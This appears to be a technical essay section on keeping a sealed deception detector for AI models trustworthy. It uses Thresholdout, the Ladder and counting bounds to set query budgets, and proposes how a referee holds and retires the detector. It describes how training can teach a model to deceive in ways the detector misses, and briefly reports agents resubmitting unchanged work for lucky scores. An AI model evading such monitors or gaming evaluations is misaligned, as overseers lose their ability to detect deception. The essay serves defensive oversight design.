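In a second 2015 paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues presented Thresholdout, an algorithm that makes a test set, or holdout set, last longer. The analyst can look freely at a training set but can reach the holdout set only through the algorithm. For each question, the analyst chooses a rule that gives each case a value between 0 and 1, and wants to know the average value over the whole population of cases. For example, if the value is 1 when a detector catches a true case and 0 when it misses one, the average is recall.

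Whoever runs the algorithm chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. The steps are:

1. Add a random amount to T to get a working threshold.
2. When a question arrives, refuse to answer if the budget is used up.
3. Otherwise, calculate the average on both sets, and add a new random amount to the working threshold for this one comparison.
4. If the two averages differ by no more than that, report the training average and leave the budget alone.
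5. If they differ by more, report the holdout average plus a random amount, reduce the budget by one, and draw a new working threshold.

The random amounts come from Laplace distributions, which are symmetric around zero, with scales of 2σ for the working threshold, 4σ for each comparison and σ for the reported average. Without the random amounts, an analyst could change a question slightly, watch for the point where the answer switches, and work out the exact holdout average.

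Suppose a developer is tuning a probe on model organisms and sets T at 4 percentage points. Recall is 88% on the open organisms and 86% on the sealed ones, so Thresholdout returns 88%. The budget stays the same because this answer reveals almost nothing about the sealed organisms. The developer then tries a different layer, and recall rises to 95% on the open organisms but falls to 81% on the sealed ones. Thresholdout now returns about 81% and reduces the budget by one.

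The theorem covers m questions, a tolerance τ and a failure probability β. A question overfits if its training average is more than τ/2 away from the true average μ. Let aᵢ be the answer to question i, and Zᵢ the number of questions up to and including i that overfit. With T = 3τ/4 and σ = τ/(96 ln(4m/β)),

P(for some i, Zᵢ < B and |aᵢ − μᵢ| ≥ τ) ≤ β

This holds if the number of independent holdout cases is at least of the order of

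(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min(B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ)))

All the answers are probably accurate until B questions have overfitted. You can ask a very large number of questions as long as few of them overfit.

The theorem can't be used directly to set a budget, because the constants hidden in "of the order of" are too large. For 100 questions, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 5 points and a 5% failure probability, its full formula requires about 55 million cases. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof are not meant to be applied directly, and they used much looser settings in their simulation. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random attributes unrelated to the labels. The simulated analyst chose 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets, although no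 classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. When the analyst could access the holdout set only through Thresholdout, this overfitting disappeared. In a second simulation, where 20 attributes did carry information, the analyst still found a good classifier.

Thresholdout is better suited to tuning a detector than to auditing a production model, because an auditor who used it in the ordinary way would give trainers the reserved detector's scores on every open prompt. However, the theorem also holds when the first estimate doesn't come from a training set. One proposal is for a developer to predict the flag rate from an unreserved text monitor, and for a referee to then confirm or correct the prediction.

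### Counting the possible answers

A simpler argument from the same paper gives a budget that a developer can calculate by hand. Suppose the trainers ask k yes-or-no questions, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers. There are 2ᵏ possible series of answers, and each series leads to one next question. So before the referee looks at any sealed case, there are at most 2ᵏ candidates for that question. If each candidate has a probability β of getting a misleading result from a random sample, the probability that the one actually asked gets a misleading result is at most

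2ᵏ × β

The value of β comes from Hoeffding's bound, which limits how far the average of n independent cases is likely to be from the true average. For an error greater than ε,

β ≤ 2e^(−2ε²n)

Suppose a developer asks whether the detector flags more than a certain share of a model's responses, and wants the measured share to be within 5 percentage points of the true one. With 2,000 independent prompts, β is at most 2e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00009. After nine answers, the failure probability for the next result is at most 512 × 0.00009, or about 4.6%. After ten, the bound is about 9.3%. With 4,000 prompts, the bound is still below 5% after 23 answers. Each further answer doubles the number of possible histories, so keeping the same guarantee takes ln 2/(2ε²), or about 139, more prompts.

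These figures cover only the next result. To cover every result at once, the developer has to count all the questions that could arise at any stage, which is 1 + 2 + 4 and so on. By that count, 2,000 prompts are enough for nine questions in total, and 4,000 are enough for 23. If the trainers had fixed all their questions in advance, 2,000 prompts would have been enough for 550.

Hoeffding's bound is looser than necessary when the rates are low, as they usually are for a detector. Suppose a model passes if the detector flags at most 2% of its answers, and the developer only needs to be confident that no model with a true rate above 5% passes. With 2,000 prompts, a Chernoff bound, which takes the low rates into account, then allows 30 pass-or-fail answers instead of nine.

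Related cases, by contrast, reduce the query budget. If 2,000 transcripts came from 100 organisms, with 20 transcripts each and the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, they would be equivalent to only about 300 independent cases. Hoeffding's bound requires about 740 to keep the failure probability of even the first result under 5%, so the budget would be zero.

### Why pass or fail is cheaper than a score

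A flag rate rounded to the nearest percentage point has 101 possible values, so each answer multiplies the number of possible histories by 101 instead of 2. The extra detail uses up the prompts several times as fast and gives more help to trainers who are looking for small improvements.

The detector can be queried more times if failures are rare. In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) propose that the holder of a test set reveal only whether a hypothesis passed. They show that if someone tests at most s hypotheses and stops after k of them pass, the probability of accepting any false hypothesis is at most sᵏ × p, where p is the probability of error for a single test. The same bound holds if they stop after k failures. The last two rows of the table apply this result to the detector, with p from Hoeffding's bound. All the figures in the table are for keeping every result within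 5 points, with an overall failure probability below 5%.

| What the referee releases | Questions with 2,000 prompts | Questions with 4,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate to the nearest point | 2 | 4 |
| Pass or fail, with no limit on failures | 9 | 23 |
| Pass or fail, with new prompts after the second failure | 23 | About 3,480 |
| Pass or fail, with new prompts after the first failure | 550 | About 12 million |

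The last row has such a high limit because it assumes the trainers continue as planned after every pass, in which case they could have listed all the checks before running the first one. This is another argument for the stop-only rule. The trainers do learn something from a failure, so the developer should either replace the prompts afterwards or use a row that allows for more failures.

Sometimes people need an actual number, for example to publish it. Nakkiran and Błasiok recommend keeping another small holdout set for this and using it only on the hypotheses that passed. A referee could similarly keep a second set of prompts and use it to measure the flag rate only for the model that the developer is about to release.

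### The Ladder

Contestants in a competition want to know their scores, so the organisers can't report only a pass or fail. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions. It compares each new submission with the contestant's best so far. If the new one is better by more than a fixed margin, the Ladder reports its score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, and the contestant learns only that the submission wasn't a clear improvement.

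Scores run from 0 to 1, so with a margin of 0.05 the reported score can improve only about 20 times, however many submissions the contestant makes, and this limits the information released. For k submissions and n cases, the Ladder's worst-case error scales roughly as (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas with ordinary scores it can scale as √(k/n). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) adds randomness and reduces the error to the order of 1/n^0.4. The original Ladder's guarantee requires tens of thousands of cases for 100 submissions, a margin of 5 points and a total error of up to 10 points.

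In practice the Ladder worked well with fewer labels. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own margin, using 4,000 labels and the voting attack described above. Its bias stayed small, while ordinary scores became badly inflated. They also used the Ladder to rerun a real contest from the competition site Kaggle, with 1,785 submissions, and got nearly the same ranking as the original.

The Ladder is reasonable for comparing versions of a detector on sealed organisms, but it is a poor choice for auditing production models because it rewards trainers for pursuing the best score.

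### Whether reuse does as much damage in practice

The bounds assume that the analyst might use every answer in the worst possible way. Real test sets have lasted much longer than the bounds suggest. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had been reusing for almost a decade. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

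The ranking of the models hardly changed. Each point of improvement on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. If researchers had overfitted their models to the old images, the later models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably slightly harder.

Kaggle offers a similar test because it ranks contestants on one set of cases during a competition and on another at the end. Dwork and colleagues cited its competitions as clear evidence that reuse leads to overfitting, but a later systematic comparison, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, 2019), reports "little evidence of substantial overfitting".

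*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of what happens when researchers choose settings such as the learning rate by looking at the test set. The researchers trained 36,000 models, trying 30 random combinations of settings in each run. They compared the combination that did best on the test set with the one that did best on a separate validation set. Choosing on the test set inflated average accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a small test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The ranking of the models stayed the same on CIFAR-10, and only two neighbouring models swapped places on MRPC. On CIFAR-10, both methods picked the same combination in nearly half of the runs, so choosing on the test set made no difference in those runs. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*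 (2025) likewise found no overtuning in about 60% of the tuning runs it analysed.

A developer with a reserved detector will probably be less lucky. With 2,000 cases instead of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's test set, the worst-case inflation from a given number of submissions is five times as large. A test set is also harder to overfit when there are many possible answers, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), and a detector has only two verdicts compared with ImageNet's thousand classes. On the MRPC test, which also has two possible answers and few cases, inflation was several times as large as on CIFAR-10.

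How people use the test matters too. Fregonara and colleagues drew their settings at random, without looking at earlier results, and warn that this is a weak way to exploit a test set. Trainers trying to fix a model that failed will study each result closely. In the automated research described earlier, some agents resubmitted unchanged methods, hoping for a better score.

The evidence therefore suggests that a developer who slightly exceeds a limit of nine questions hasn't ruined the prompts. It doesn't justify having no limit, because people who submit image classifiers rarely have much to gain from one more lucky submission, whereas a release worth billions of dollars may depend on a single pass.

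### What these guarantees don't cover

All of these results protect a fixed sample of test cases. They ensure that the flag rate on the sealed prompts is close to the rate on other prompts of the same kind, but not that a flag still indicates what it used to.

Suppose a model deceives users in 30% of its answers and the detector catches 90% of those, so it flags 27% of all answers (ignoring false alarms). The developer then changes the training, and the model learns to deceive in a way that the detector catches only 5% of the time. The flag rate falls to 1.5% on the sealed prompts and on any new prompts the developer collects. The measurement is accurate and every theorem above holds, but the model deceives users just as often as before. The same thing happens if the detector stops working through drift, and fresh prompts can't solve either problem.

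A developer can apply the counting argument to the detector as well, although Dwork and colleagues did not. Suppose that each misaligned model the trainers might produce has a 10% chance of getting past a detector they know nothing about. One yes-or-no answer lets them choose between two models, so the chance that their choice gets past the detector is at most 20%. After two answers it is at most 40%, and after three, 80%. After four, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. Using more prompts doesn't lower the bound, because the 10% comes from the detector's own errors. If drift has raised the miss rate to 40%, a single answer raises the bound to 80%.

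That is a worst case, and trainers who aren't trying to fool the detector will probably do less damage. But the assumption behind it may be too optimistic. If all probes of a certain kind share a blind spot, trainers could stumble on it while working with a different probe, without querying the reserved one, and the 10% would be wrong from the start. The earlier calculation shows that there are enough prompts for nine questions, but the detector may not stay reliable through nine audits.

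### What counts as a query

The rest of this section proposes a procedure for using a reserved detector under a query budget. The numbers come from the arithmetic above rather than from any developer's practice.

Most uses of the detector are easy to classify by asking whether anyone can act on the result, but a few are not.

| Use of the detector | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| The referee scores the production model and tells anyone the result | Yes |
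| The referee stops a run without giving a reason | Yes, because the stop reveals the result |
| The referee stores a score that nobody can see | Not until someone opens it |
| A program uses scores to choose a checkpoint | Yes, once for every score |
| The referee repeats a check after a technical fault | Yes, and the first check counts too if anyone saw its result |
| The referee tests benign twins made from the finished model | Yes |
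| The referee tests other organisms, and the trainers don't see the results | No, but the log should record which organisms |
| The referee tests a canary with its own probe | No |
| Someone uses the scores to filter training data or set a reward | This is training on the detector, so the developer should retire it |

The referee can collect and store scores throughout a run without using up the budget. If the model later misbehaves, investigators can open the stored scores to find out when they began to change. Once opened, the scores count as queries for any model whose training the investigation might influence.

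### Setting the budget

Suppose a developer has 2,000 independent prompts and plans three stop-only checks per run. If the rules allow two restarts, there can be at most three runs and nine checks. The prompts are just enough for nine checks, even if several fail.

Restarts need a tighter limit than prompts. If each misaligned run has a 10% chance of getting past the detector, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of three misaligned runs gets past is 27%. With a miss rate of 40%, it is 78%. Doubling the number of prompts would change neither figure. The developer should therefore estimate the miss rate on model organisms before deciding how many restarts to allow.

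Everyone who queries a detector should also share one budget and one log. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that if one contestant opens several accounts, the number of cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Similarly, five teams in a company with nine queries each can learn from 45 answers if they talk to one another.

### Who holds the detector and what they release

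The people who train the model shouldn't hold the detector, its threshold or the sealed prompts. A referee, either a separate team in the company or an outside evaluator, could hold them and run the checks. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest a similar arrangement for scientific journals, which could keep part of a dataset in a vault and use it to check papers before publication. A probe reads activations, so an outside evaluator would need access to the model's internals, or would have to run the probe on the developer's machines without letting the trainers copy it. The referee's pay and promotion shouldn't depend on whether the model ships.

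Before each check, the person requesting it writes down which model they want to test, what would count as a pass, and what they will do after either result. The referee adds the answer and the names of everyone who received it. Later, someone records what the trainers actually changed. The developer needs this last entry most when judging how much information has leaked, because two failures that each led to a new training recipe are much more worrying than nine passes that changed nothing.

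The referee normally releases only "pass" or "fail", never the flagged transcripts, and the trainers use other detectors to look for the cause of a failure.

The query limit needs an exception for emergencies. If the detector flags something that could hurt people, the referee should show the transcripts to whoever needs them, even though this may end the detector's usefulness as independent evidence. The developer reserved the detector to find such cases, so withholding one to protect the query budget would defeat the purpose.

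### Checking the detector before the model

Most checks of whether the detector still works shouldn't involve the production model. After each major stage of training, the referee can test the canaries, then build organisms from a copy of the current model and measure the detector's recall on them. These tests can reveal drift, which a query budget doesn't prevent.

The referee should check the detector on the organisms before querying it on the production model. If recall on the organisms has fallen below the limit the developer set beforehand, a pass from the production model would mean very little, so the referee should postpone that query. If the detector still works on the organisms, the referee can use the query on the production model.

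Organisms also become less reliable as a test when a developer keeps adjusting the probe to them. Thresholdout or the Ladder could help with this.

### When to retire the prompts or the detector

Prompts and detectors wear out separately, so the developer should replace the prompts when their query budget runs out or when copies appear in the training data. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, says that a test set can never again be a true test set once information about it reaches the person building the model. It recommends keeping several test sets and turning each old one into a validation set, which people can use freely for development.

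When the referee brings in new prompts, comparing them with the old ones can show whether overuse has distorted the results. Suppose the detector flags 2% of the current model's answers on the old prompts and 6% on the new ones. The new prompts may be harder, as Recht and colleagues found with images. To check, the referee also scores a model saved before the first query. If that model's flag rate also rises by about 4 points, the new prompts are probably harder. If its rate is the same on both sets, the current model has probably overfitted to the old prompts. The referee should log this comparison as a query, because it includes the current model.

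New prompts won't rescue a detector that has itself become compromised. The developer should retire the detector if any of these things happens:

- it has used up its allowed number of failures and restarts
- someone has trained on its scores, or on data selected with them
- its weights, training examples or flagged transcripts have reached the trainers
- its recall on current organisms has fallen below the limit, and a new threshold doesn't restore it

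A retired detector can be useful for everyday monitoring and for diagnosing failures, where independence matters less. Its replacement should be ready before anyone needs it, because a detector built in a hurry after a failed audit will reflect what people have just learned from that audit. The replacement should also differ from the old detector in more than its random seed, or the trainers will know something about it before its first query.
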